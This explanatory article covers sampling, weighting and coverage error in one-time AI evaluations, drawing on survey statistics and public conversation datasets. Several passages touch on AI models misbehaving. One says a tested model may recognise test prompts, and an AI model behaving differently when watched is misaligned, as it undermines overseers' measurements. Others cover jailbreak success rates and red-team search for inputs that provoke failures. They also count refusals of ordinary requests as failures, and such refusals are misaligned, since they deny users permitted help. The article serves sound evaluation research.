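# Sampling and timing in one-time evaluations of AI models

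## What a one-time evaluation estimates

An AI evaluation is any systematic assessment of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour, safety or effects in the world. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives this broad definition in its glossary, but notes that developers often use "evals" to mean automated tests against a fixed set of questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes such tests as increasingly central to how organisations compare models, since they run cheaply at scale and apply in the same way to every model.

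In a one-time evaluation, an evaluator collects some inputs, sends them to one version of a model under chosen settings, has a judge (a person or another AI model) label each response, and reports the share of responses that got a given label. If the evaluator finds a false claim in 4 of 1,000 responses, that result strictly describes only those 1,000 responses, which one version produced on one date, but almost everyone wants to know more than that. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, illustrates this with a model that answered 430 of 500 questions, a number people report because they expect it to hold for questions outside the 500.

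A one-time evaluation can estimate a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed questions or across the wider universe of similar questions. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they treat the benchmark's questions as only one of many possible samples. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Some evaluators deliberately limit their claims to the fixed questions. For example, *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, treats its reported score as a census of a locked bank of tasks and disclaims any inference about business tasks in the world.

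Even the wider claim may not cover what a reader cares about. For a graduate science test, it covers only similar graduate science questions, and most people don't use an assistant for those.

### The quantity behind the score

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study is after its estimand. Often an evaluator is after the prevalence of some behaviour, meaning the share of messages, conversations or tasks in which it occurs. That estimand is a weighted sum:

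$$\theta(t, v) = \sum_x p_t(x)\, q_v(x)$$

Here $x$ ranges over every input the system might receive, including any conversation that came before it. The weight $p_t(x)$ is the share of use that $x$ makes up at time $t$, and $q_v(x)$ is the probability that version $v$ shows the behaviour when it receives $x$. This is a probability because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. "Version" must mean the whole deployed system: the model with its system prompt, tools, settings, safety filters and serving software.

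The table describes a hypothetical assistant with three kinds of use. Each kind's failure rate is an average over many inputs.

| Kind of use | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| Coding tasks | 15% | 1% | 0.15 points |
| Long personal conversations | 5% | 4% | 0.20 points |
| All use | 100% | | 0.43% |

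Suppose three evaluators test this assistant on the same day, with perfect judges and as many runs as they like. One samples the real traffic and gets 0.43%. Another builds a test set in which each kind makes up a third and gets 1.7%, four times as much. The third tests only short chats and gets 0.1%. All three calculations are correct, and the results differ only because the evaluators gave the three kinds different weights.

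Either factor can also change without the other. If long personal conversations grow from 5% to 10% of use and short chats shrink to 75%, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.63% even though the model has not changed. If the mix stays the same and a new version halves the failure rate in long conversations, the overall rate falls to 0.33%. If both happen, the overall rate is 0.425%, almost the same as at the start, so someone who tracks only the total would miss both changes.

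The choice of weights has the same effect in real data. Martinez (2026), in *Measuring GEO Visibility*, used published rates at which a search engine shows an AI-generated answer for three groups of queries. The overall rate is 39.7% with one set of weights and 70.5% with another, even though the rates within each group stay the same.

The choice of weights usually affects rankings less than it affects the rates themselves. If one system beats another in every kind of use, no choice of weights can reverse the order, as Martinez points out. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from software repositories, after reweighting the results so that every repository counted equally. Of the 45 pairs, the change of weights was the deciding obstacle to naming a winner in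 just one. In 39, the gap was already too small or too uncertain to name one. For example, two of the leading entries, at 79.2% and 78.8%, are two tasks apart. A careless choice of weights therefore does the most harm when the rate itself matters, as it usually does for a safety claim.

### Population, frame and sample

Survey researchers have terms for the gap between a tally and a claim about a population, and they often teach them with a 1936 magazine poll. The *Literary Digest*, a popular American weekly, mailed presidential ballots to 10 million people and got about 2.4 million back. The final count, reprinted on the history site History Matters, was 1,293,669 votes for Alf Landon and 972,897 for Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won the election in a landslide.

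Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* uses the case to distinguish four groups of people. The target population is everyone the claim is about, here the voters of 1936. The sampling frame is the list the researcher has, here 10 million names taken mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. The sample is the part of the frame the researcher picks. The *Digest* picked all of it, so the poll had no sampling error. The respondents are the people who answered, 24% of those who got a ballot.

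If those ballots had been a random sample of the electorate, the usual formula would have given a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point. The poll's estimate of Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote was off by 19.6 points.

*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) attributes more of the poll's error to nonresponse than to the mailing list, though people still disagree about this. The usual explanation is that the list overrepresented people with telephones and cars, who were better off during the Depression and leaned towards Landon. Lusinchi used a Gallup poll from May 1937 that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. He estimates that Roosevelt had 62.5% of the two-party vote nationally, 56.6% among everyone on the mailing list, and 42.9% among those who returned the ballot. By these estimates,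 the list accounts for 5.9 points of the error and nonresponse for 13.7, and the poll would have predicted the right winner if everyone on the list had replied.

The evidence for this split is thin, because it rests on 764 people from a quota sample, and Lusinchi had to correct the non-repliers' votes with factors he could check only for those who replied. Using the same Gallup poll in 1988, Peverill Squire attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. Both gaps were large by either estimate, and a bigger mailing to the same kind of list would not have closed them. Weighting might have helped a little, because the magazine had also asked how people voted in 1932. *Roosevelt Predicted to Win* (Lohr and Brick, 2017) found that weighting the ballots by those answers predicts a Roosevelt win but leaves a very large bias.

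In an AI evaluation, the target population is all the uses of the system, under stated conditions and over a stated period, that the result is meant to describe. The frame is the log, benchmark or set of prompts that the evaluator can draw on. The sample is the part of the frame that the evaluator runs through the model, and the respondents are the runs that return something the judge can score. Few papers state all of this, though it takes only a couple of lines. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) does so in a small table. For one of its two studies, the table lists the population as 68,371 rated responses from 1,500 participants and the estimand as their mean satisfaction, so readers can quickly see how far the result might generalize.

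### Where the errors come in

Survey researchers call all these gaps together "total survey error". Citro's *Chinks in the armor* repeats one standard breakdown into sampling error and seven other kinds, including frame, nonresponse, measurement and data processing errors. Groves and Lyberg's *Total survey error* acknowledges that most surveys never estimate every kind, and argues that the framework's lasting value is at the design stage, when a researcher can still decide where to spend the money. Four of the kinds apply to AI evaluations almost unchanged.

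Coverage error arises when the frame lacks part of the target population. If the evaluator's prompts contain no long personal conversations, the best possible result for the invented assistant is 0.24%, a little over half the truth. Weighting can't repair this, since there is no measured rate to put the weight on. Huang labels such a comparison "unsupported" and lets it stand only for the part of the population that the data do cover. (How large the bias gets depends on how much is missing and how differently the model behaves there.)

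Selection error arises between the frame and the sample, often through routine data cleaning. Martinez notes that an evaluator who removes duplicate prompts from a log and then counts each remaining text once has replaced the distribution of events with a distribution of types. A request that ten thousand people typed now counts as much as one that a single person typed, so the average no longer describes traffic, though that is fine for some purposes.

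Missing answers in an AI evaluation are refusals, timeouts and crashed runs. Evaluators tend to drop them or try again, and many papers don't report their rule for doing so. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports re-running items with unscorable responses until fewer than 10% of a model's responses on a benchmark were unscorable, and discarding a score only if more than 75% of its items remained unscorable. In principle, a score could be based on only a quarter of its items, about the response rate of the *Digest* poll.

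Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 conversations in the true proportions and half of the 500 long ones crash. Dropping the 250 crashed runs lowers the estimated failure rate from 0.43% to about 0.34%, even if the crashes are random among the long conversations. The error could be much larger if the crashed conversations were the ones going badly, since counting all of them as failures gives 2.8%. Refusals are harder to handle than crashes because a refusal is a failure when a user wants help with a spreadsheet but the right answer when a tester asks for help with a weapon. The evaluator therefore has to define how refusals count in the estimand before running the test.

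Measurement error comes from the judge. On AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for AI agents that work in a web browser, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under human experts' labels, while GPT-4o ranked first under labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. Even a fairly good judge can greatly distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour. A judge that catches every real failure but also flags one good response in 200 would report a failure rate of 0.93% for the invented assistant, and more than half of its flags would be false.

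*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the survey framework to model evaluation under the name "total evaluation error". Using 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing found that the choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Adding prompts does not reduce the variance from the choice of judge, so an evaluator who relies on more prompts for precision will be overconfident. The framework covers the reliability of the measurement, but not whether the judge is right or whether the items cover the thing of interest, so its corrected error bars do not account for gaps in the sampling frame.

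### Ordinary use, provocation and best performance

Plenty of evaluations aim at something other than ordinary use, and for those an average over traffic would be the wrong answer.

To estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use, an evaluation needs inputs that resemble that use in kind and proportion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes past conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next response. The resulting rates predicted misbehaviour after release better than rates from adversarially selected production data. One would expect this, because adversarial selection changes the proportions of different kinds of input.

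A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, wants to know whether anyone can provoke the behaviour. Its estimand is closer to the largest $q_v(x)$ that a determined search can find, which does not depend on the weights. Suppose the team finds an input on which the invented assistant fails nine times in ten, and one conversation in a million contains that input. This adds 0.00009 percentage points to the prevalence, and a random sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including the input even once. But an attacker who knows the input can choose to use it, and will then see a 90% failure rate. A low prevalence is therefore no evidence that a behaviour is hard to provoke. Nor does a 30% success rate over a red team's own prompts estimate prevalence, because those prompts do not represent any population of inputs, and the rate depends as much on the team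 as on the model.

Testing what a model can do at its best requires tasks near the limit of its ability, good tools, careful prompting and perhaps several attempts. The network's best-practice document treats this work, called capability elicitation, as a separate step in running an evaluation. On tau2-bench, another benchmark for agents, Huang reports that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds raises scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over a single attempt. The single-attempt score is the relevant one for someone who asks only once, but it's too low for someone worried about what a patient user could get out of the system.

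NIST's ARIA programme deliberately separates questions like these. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming probes hostile use, and field testing examines the system in realistic scenarios with human users. Martinez makes a similar distinction, and says that a controlled benchmark or a panel weighted by someone's priorities is not a failed attempt to estimate usage. The test set with equal thirds is a reasonable design for a developer who cares equally about three products, but its 1.7% is misleading when quoted as the rate that users encounter.

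### What to count

The hypothetical assistant fails in 0.43% of conversations. Its failure rate per message or per user can be quite different.

Suppose a short chat contains 2 replies from the model, a coding task 10 and a long personal conversation 40, and each failed conversation contains exactly one bad reply. A thousand conversations then contain 5,100 replies, of which 4.3 are bad on average, so the rate per message is 0.08%. Long conversations make up 5% of the conversations but contain 39% of the replies. Calculating the share of bad replies within each conversation and then averaging over conversations gives 0.06%. Either number could be described as "the share of bad replies". Martinez warns about the same ambiguity with citations, where a share of the total differs from an average of per-answer shares.

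The share of users who encounter a failure is higher than the share of conversations that contain one. Suppose each user has 100 conversations a month and failures occur independently. If everyone has the same mix of uses, 35% of users encounter at least one failure in the month. If each user sticks to one kind of use, so that some only chat, some only code and a few have only long personal conversations, the share falls to 22% because the failures are concentrated among fewer users. In that case, 98% of the users who have only long personal conversations encounter at least one. The rate per conversation is 0.43% in both cases, so even a developer who knows it exactly can't tell how many users encountered a failure without records that link conversations to users.

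## Where test inputs come from and what each source leaves out

Usually only the company that runs an assistant has records like that. Everyone else has to find test inputs elsewhere, and even the company can't use everything it stores. The main sources are providers' logs, public collections of conversations, fixed benchmarks, prompts that models write, and prompts that people write to provoke a failure. Each is a sampling frame that leaves out some users or uses.

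### A provider's own logs

Inputs enter a log when customers use the product, which makes logs the natural frame for estimating prevalence. Still, researchers who study logs rarely work with all of them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations, took one message from each, and published their rules for what could enter. The sample covers only the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro). It therefore has nobody on a Business, Enterprise or Education plan, and none of the companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that lets other software call a model. From the consumer traffic, the researchers then removed:

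- users who had opted out of sharing their messages for model training
- users who gave their age as under 18
- conversations that users had deleted
- banned or deactivated accounts
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in

There are good reasons for these rules, but they could affect a safety estimate a lot. The banned users presumably include many who were trying to misuse the model, and people probably delete very personal conversations more often than ones about recipes.

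The list leaves out temporary chats, which users keep out of their saved history, and uploaded files. Both matter to an evaluator who wants to reuse logs as test inputs. A provider can't sample temporary chats it has deleted, and a request to summarise an attached contract becomes a different input without the contract.

Anthropic (2026) draws on a wider range of traffic in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. It continuously samples ordinary chats, sessions in Cowork and Claude Code (products for longer tasks and for programming), and API traffic sent directly to Anthropic. The sample leaves out companies that run Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, since their traffic takes a separate route. The trade news site PPC Land noted this gap in an earlier edition.

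Sampling from more products changes the inputs, because people work differently in each. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. An evaluator with only chat logs would learn little about how the model behaves when it works alone from one instruction.

Even a complete log covers only one provider's customers. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, whereas an earlier Anthropic study found that 33% of work-related Claude conversations did. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Claude study including only conversations that might involve an occupational task. A developer who used either mix to test a new product could include far too much or too little coding.

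### Public collections of conversations

Outside researchers mostly rely on conversations that people agreed to make public. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors didn't need an account but had to agree to have their chats published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

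Such a page offers little to people who already pay for ChatGPT, and people with private problems have good reason to avoid it. Zhao and colleagues think that most of their users came from the IT community and that Reddit users are probably overrepresented because people shared the link there. They also think anonymity may have attracted requests people would not make from a registered account. At least one of their two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, but both flagged only 3.7%.

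WildChat also contains little of the work that people now give to AI agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat predicted failure rates in OpenAI's own traffic to within a factor of about three on average, but was much less accurate for failures involving tools and long-running tasks. About 67% of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

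Researchers often narrow a source further before sampling from it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI", but its analysis starts from the 478,498 English conversations and drops those with an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. It then takes a random sample of 100,000, which represents only the conversations that remained.

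The other large collection comes from a website for trying out models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, published a million conversations with 25 models, which visitors could talk to one at a time or compare side by side. The site was free and required no registration. According to the paper, most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) therefore treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in them.

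WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each have their own peculiarities. *WildVis* (2024), which introduces a tool for exploring both datasets, reports a distinct cluster of people writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. More generally, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public datasets lean towards casual use.

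*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 models. Recruiting participants instead of waiting for visitors largely fixes the problem of who takes part, at least for Britain and the US, where the samples match the census. But the researchers deliberately focused on values and controversial issues, where they expected people to disagree, so even a representative group produced unrepresentative conversations. PRISM is therefore useful for studying whose views a model satisfies, but poorly suited to measuring how often it breaks code.

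Prompts written by people are not necessarily representative. Zhao and colleagues ran the same moderation tool over several sets of human-written prompts. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.53% in the crowdsourced Open Assistant, and none in Dolly, which experts wrote. An evaluator estimating how often users send toxic messages could therefore get almost any answer from zero to 6%, depending on the prompts used.

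### Benchmarks, synthetic prompts and attacks

People who build fixed benchmarks choose each question, often because it has a checkable answer or separates strong models from weak ones. Zheng and colleagues, for example, built Arena-Hard-200 from their own users' prompts. They asked three models to score each prompt from 1 to 10 on how well it would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness, and kept 200 that all three scored at 9 or higher. Although real users wrote these prompts, the selection leaves out short, easy questions. That is fine for comparing models, at least until the questions age.

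Developers use synthetic prompts, which are written by a model, when they have no suitable user traffic, as with a product that hasn't launched or a dangerous situation that users rarely meet. These prompts leave out anything that neither the developer nor the model thinks of. Alpaca, a well-known set from 2023, has 52,002 model-generated prompts. Zhao and colleagues report that they are all in one language, lead to a single exchange each, and average about 20 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 296 in WildChat. Newer generators can produce long conversations, so length is no longer the main concern. Sheahan and Carroll warn that the model being tested may recognise hand-written, synthetic and adversarial prompts as tests.

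A generator can also distort how much each request counts without anyone noticing. Martinez points out that averaging over all the rows in a file weights each family of prompts by its number of paraphrases. If a model writes fifty versions of one request and five of another, the first request counts ten times as much in the average.

People add an adversarial prompt to a test set because they expect it to work or have seen it work. Many of the jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) in WildChat are exact copies of texts circulating online. A set of adversarial prompts leaves out nearly all ordinary use, which doesn't matter if the aim is to test whether known attacks succeed. It also leaves out attacks that nobody has invented yet, so a model that resists every prompt in the set may still be vulnerable to new ones.

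### How large the error gets

A short formula gives the size of the coverage error. Let $m$ be the share of the target population that the frame leaves out, $\mu_c$ the failure rate in the covered part, and $\mu_m$ the failure rate in the missing part. The true rate is $(1-m)\mu_c + m\mu_m$, but an evaluator with perfect data on the covered part reports $\mu_c$. The coverage bias is the difference:

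$$\mu_c - \big[(1-m)\mu_c + m\mu_m\big] = m(\mu_c - \mu_m)$$

Suppose an evaluator has only short chats to test the hypothetical assistant on, and it fails in 0.1% of them. The sampling frame then leaves out coding tasks, which are 15% of all conversations and have a 1% failure rate, and long personal conversations, which are 5% and have a 4% failure rate. The assistant fails in 1.75% of this omitted 20%. The bias is 0.20 × (0.1 − 1.75) = −0.33 percentage points, so the evaluator reports a failure rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 0.43%.

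An evaluator rarely knows $\mu_m$, because that would take data on the missing part, but even a rough estimate of $m$ is useful. Suppose short chats make up 80% of use and fail 0.1% of the time, and nobody has tested the other 20%. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.08%, if nothing else fails, to 20.08%, if everything else does. To claim an overall rate below 1%, an evaluator therefore has to argue that the untested uses fail less than 4.6% of the time. That may well be true, and estimating $m$ makes the assumption explicit.

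Collecting more short chats would not help. With 10,000 of them the 95% margin of error is about 0.06 points, and with a million it is about 0.006, but both estimates centre on 0.1%. A random sample of about 400 conversations from all traffic has a standard error of 0.33 points, so its estimate would typically be about as far off as the one from a million short chats, though the latter would look much more trustworthy. Combining two sources helps only if one contains what the other lacks, and adding LMSYS-Chat-1M to WildChat probably brings in very few people doing confidential work on a company account.

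### Heavy users and duplicates

A few users can supply a large part of a sampling frame. In WildChat, 211 users sent one jailbreak text 3,903 times, or about 18 times each. The problem is larger in WildChat-4.8M, a later, bigger release. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that one filter removed 3,099 hashed IP addresses and 677,000 conversations, about 218 per address, while the remaining data had 1.4 per address. The analysis also uses only conversations from before September 2024 because later traffic had huge spikes.

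When many people send the same request, the repeats belong in an estimate of traffic. When one person's script sends the same request a thousand times, the repeats belong in an estimate of server load but not in an estimate of how people use the assistant. These cases can be hard to tell apart without user accounts. Zheng and colleagues kept all duplicates to reflect real use. They found that two of their 20 topic clusters contained many prompts built from the same template, possibly by scripts, and warned that their topic chart might not match real-world topics.

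Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples of messages from about 130,000 ChatGPT users. The first weights each user by how many messages they send, and the second takes at most six messages from each user. The first sample describes the average message, while the second comes closer to describing the average user. If an assistant's failures are concentrated among a few people with long personal conversations, the two samples could give very different failure rates.

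Samples can also leave out light users. When Anthropic linked survey answers to usage data for about 9,700 people, it excluded respondents with fewer than five sessions to reduce noise. That makes sense for describing each person's habits, but the results don't cover people who tried Claude a few times and gave up.

### Measuring what benchmark suites leave uncovered

A developer might hope to close the gaps by running many benchmarks at once. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much such a suite still leaves uncovered. Wang starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculates how strongly the benchmarks correlate across models. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix describe how the variation in scores divides among independent directions. From them Wang computes the suite's effective dimensionality,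 where $k$ is the number of benchmarks:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimensionality of twelve benchmarks ranges from 1, if they are perfectly correlated, to 12, if they are uncorrelated. For two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.9, it is about 1.1.

The benchmark suites Wang studied contain far fewer independent measurements than their length suggests. For a suite of twelve well-known benchmarks, Wang estimates 2.1 across 295 models and 4.8 across the better-scoring half. The estimate is 7.1 for a more varied set of 31 benchmarks that includes coding and agent tasks. Wang also split the twelve benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two halves had different top models, and on average 2.83 of the top five changed. This is good evidence that winning on six benchmarks doesn't mean winning on six others, although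 some swapping is inevitable because the leading models score so close together.

The theoretical part is less convincing. Wang derives a limit on how far apart two models' abilities could be while their scores stay the same, and reports that this "blind spot" is 52 to 127 times larger than the statistical noise. More questions from the same benchmarks would not shrink it. But for the twelve-benchmark suite the limit is 27.6 standardised units, while every model lies within 7.3 units of the centre, so no two models can be more than 14.6 units apart. The limit therefore rules nothing out, and the large ratios shouldn't be read as measured gaps.

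Effective dimensionality also doesn't reflect how people use a model. Suppose every model fails 40 times as often in long personal conversations as in short chats. Tests of the two would correlate perfectly and count as a single dimension, so by this measure dropping the long conversations would lose nothing. But dropping them would lower the hypothetical assistant's estimated failure rate from 0.43% to 0.24%. The measure also depends on which models are in the table, as the jump from 2.1 to 4.8 shows. Wang's suite has no safety or preference benchmarks.

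Zhao and colleagues measured coverage another way, by training a small model on each of several collections and checking how well it predicted the opening prompts in the others. The model trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in Open Assistant and ShareGPT, a set of chats that ChatGPT users had shared, better than any model except the ones trained on those collections. This suggests that WildChat is the broadest of the public collections, but the comparison leaves out people who appear in none of them.

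### The case for unrepresentative test sets

Many evaluators deliberately choose unrepresentative inputs, for good reasons. Seeing 100 failures from the hypothetical assistant would take about 23,000 random conversations, but only 2,500 long personal ones. Easy prompts also do little to separate models. When Zheng and colleagues compared 50 of the prompts their scoring method rated best with 50 it rated worst, GPT-4 won 52% of users' votes against GPT-3.5 on the best prompts and 22% on the worst.

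Rankings can also survive a large change of frame. Zheng and colleagues built a small safety benchmark of 50 jailbreak conversations by taking the top five attempts against each of ten models. They also counted successful jailbreaks in the full logs, so it's possible to compare the two:

| Model | Successful jailbreaks, share of all logged conversations | Success rate on the 50 chosen jailbreaks |
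|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.18% | 16% |
| Claude-2 | 0.8% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.2% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 1.5% | 34% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.7% | 66% |
| Alpaca-13B | 3.4% | 74% |

Apart from a tie, the order is the same in both columns. Sheahan and Carroll found something similar with recent models. They ranked the models using WildChat prompts and again using Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations to look for high-stakes misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models.

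But the rates on the chosen jailbreaks are 22 to 90 times higher than in the logs, and because the factor differs between models, dividing by a constant wouldn't recover the log rates. The agreement on rankings is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 50 jailbreaks came from the same logs, and Sheahan and Carroll suspect that Petri's overall scores may partly reflect common failures, such as made-up facts, that any set of prompts would reveal. If so, we can learn little from the agreement about the rare, serious failures that Petri is meant to find.

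A hand-picked set also reveals mainly the failures somebody thought to look for. GPT-5.1 Thinking had a strange habit of using its search tool as a calculator, and Sheahan and Carroll saw it at a similar rate when the model answered ordinary WildChat conversations. Few people would probably have written a test for that in advance.

An evaluator can test risky uses far more heavily than their share of traffic, which is efficient, and still get a usable rate as long as they know that share. Testing 2,500 long personal conversations is a good use of money if the evaluator then weights them as 5% of use.

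## Selecting and weighting the sample

Weighting can correct for uneven sampling only if the evaluator knows how likely each conversation was to enter the test. Statisticians therefore use probability samples, in which every unit of the sampling frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A random tenth of last month's log qualifies. The chances don't have to be equal, so a random draw of one in 25 long personal conversations and one in 160 short chats also qualifies. A folder of conversations that users complained about doesn't, because nobody knows how likely each conversation was to draw a complaint.

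### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

The basic estimator for probability samples comes from a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson:

$$\hat\theta_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of units in the frame and $S$ is the sample. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the sample includes unit $i$. A conversation with a 1 in 25 chance of selection counts as 25 conversations, representing itself and 24 others that the evaluator didn't look at.

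The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the evaluator could have drawn equals the true rate in the frame. If the draw were repeated many times, unit $i$ would appear in a fraction $\pi_i$ of the samples and add $y_i/\pi_i$ each time, so on average it would add $y_i$, whatever $\pi_i$ is. The argument requires no assumptions about the model or where its failures lie. It fails only when coverage error leaves a unit with $\pi_i = 0$, because that unit can never add anything.

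In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker recommend probability samples for AI evaluation partly because the target is a fixed set of questions or conversations. An estimate for last month's log still applies to that log even if users behave differently this month.

### Dividing the labels among kinds of use

An evaluator who can sort the frame into groups before sampling can draw a separate random sample from each group. Survey researchers call the groups strata. If stratum $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of the population, has failure rate $p_h$ and gets $n_h$ labels, the estimate is the weighted sum of the stratum rates, and its variance is

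$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\, S_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad S_h^2 = p_h(1-p_h)$$

The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance. It measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value because of random sampling.

Suppose an evaluator can collect 10,000 labels for the invented assistant. A simple random sample of all its traffic estimates the true rate of 0.43% with a standard error of about 0.065 percentage points. Proportional allocation, which matches each kind of use's share of the labels to its share of traffic, has about the same standard error, so stratifying this way gains almost nothing here.

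Neyman allocation minimises the variance for a given total by making $n_h$ proportional to $W_h S_h$, so a stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its outcomes are hard to predict. The table compares it with other ways of dividing the same 10,000 labels.

| Allocation | Short chats | Coding tasks | Long conversations | Standard error | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.065 points | 43 |
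| Neyman | 5,060 | 2,980 | 1,960 | 0.050 points | 113 |
| Equal thirds | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.054 points | 170 |
| Nearly all long | 500 | 500 | 9,000 | 0.13 points | 366 |

Proportional allocation would need about 16,800 labels to match the Neyman design. But to calculate the best allocation, the evaluator needs to know the failure rates, which the evaluation is supposed to measure. In practice, a rough guess from a small pilot is enough. An equal three-way split of the labels doesn't require the failure rates and still comes close to the optimum, provided the evaluator weights the results by traffic afterwards.

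Some conversations may also take longer to label than others. If a long conversation takes 20 times as long to read as a short chat, the best design takes the ratio of long conversations to short chats that would be best if reading times were equal and divides it by the square root of 20, about 4.5.

### Oversampling rare failures

The Neyman design samples long conversations at more than six times the rate of short chats and finds more than twice as many failures as a proportional sample. Suppose the frame is a month's log of a million conversations. Each sampled short chat represents 158 conversations, each coding task about 50 and each long conversation about 25.5. A typical sample contains 5 failures in short chats, 30 in coding tasks and 78 in long conversations. Multiplying each count by its weight gives about 4,290 failures in a million conversations, or 0.43%, whereas the raw share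 of failures in the sample is 1.13%.

Pinterest uses the same principle to measure how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the company has run daily for over a year. Its estimand is the share of a day's views that went to violating content. Each day the system draws posts with probability proportional to

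$$C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C$ is the number of views the post received, $s$ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and the exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly each matters. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every post's chance above zero. Posts without a score get the day's median, so new material stays in the frame. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and the estimator divides by the selection probabilities, much as Horvitz and Thompson's does.

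In three policy areas, sampling by both views and risk score found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as sampling by views alone with the same number of labels. Dobi and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each area, they can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the area's usual level. If the risk scores get worse, the estimates should become noisier but not biased. A single sample can also give violation rates by country or by part of the site, because the system stores how each sampled post's views divide among them.

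Outsiders can't easily check these results because Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence confidential. Finding more violations doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. The comparison showing narrower intervals comes from a simulation with 300,000 artificial posts, 0.5% of them violations.

Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, found that a sampling method that finds many failures can be less accurate at estimating the overall failure rate. They compared seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small, older language model that here classified reviews as positive or negative. With each method, they drew 200 examples to label from the 1,821 in a dataset called SST-2, and repeated this 30 times. Simple random sampling found 17 failures on average, and a method that favoured examples on which the model was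 unsure found 85. But across the three datasets, random sampling was often among the most accurate at estimating the failure rate, and a stratified method that found about 70 failures or more on each was often less accurate. DistilBERT fails on 8% to 11% of these examples, so random sampling already finds plenty of failures, and oversampling is more useful when failures are rare.

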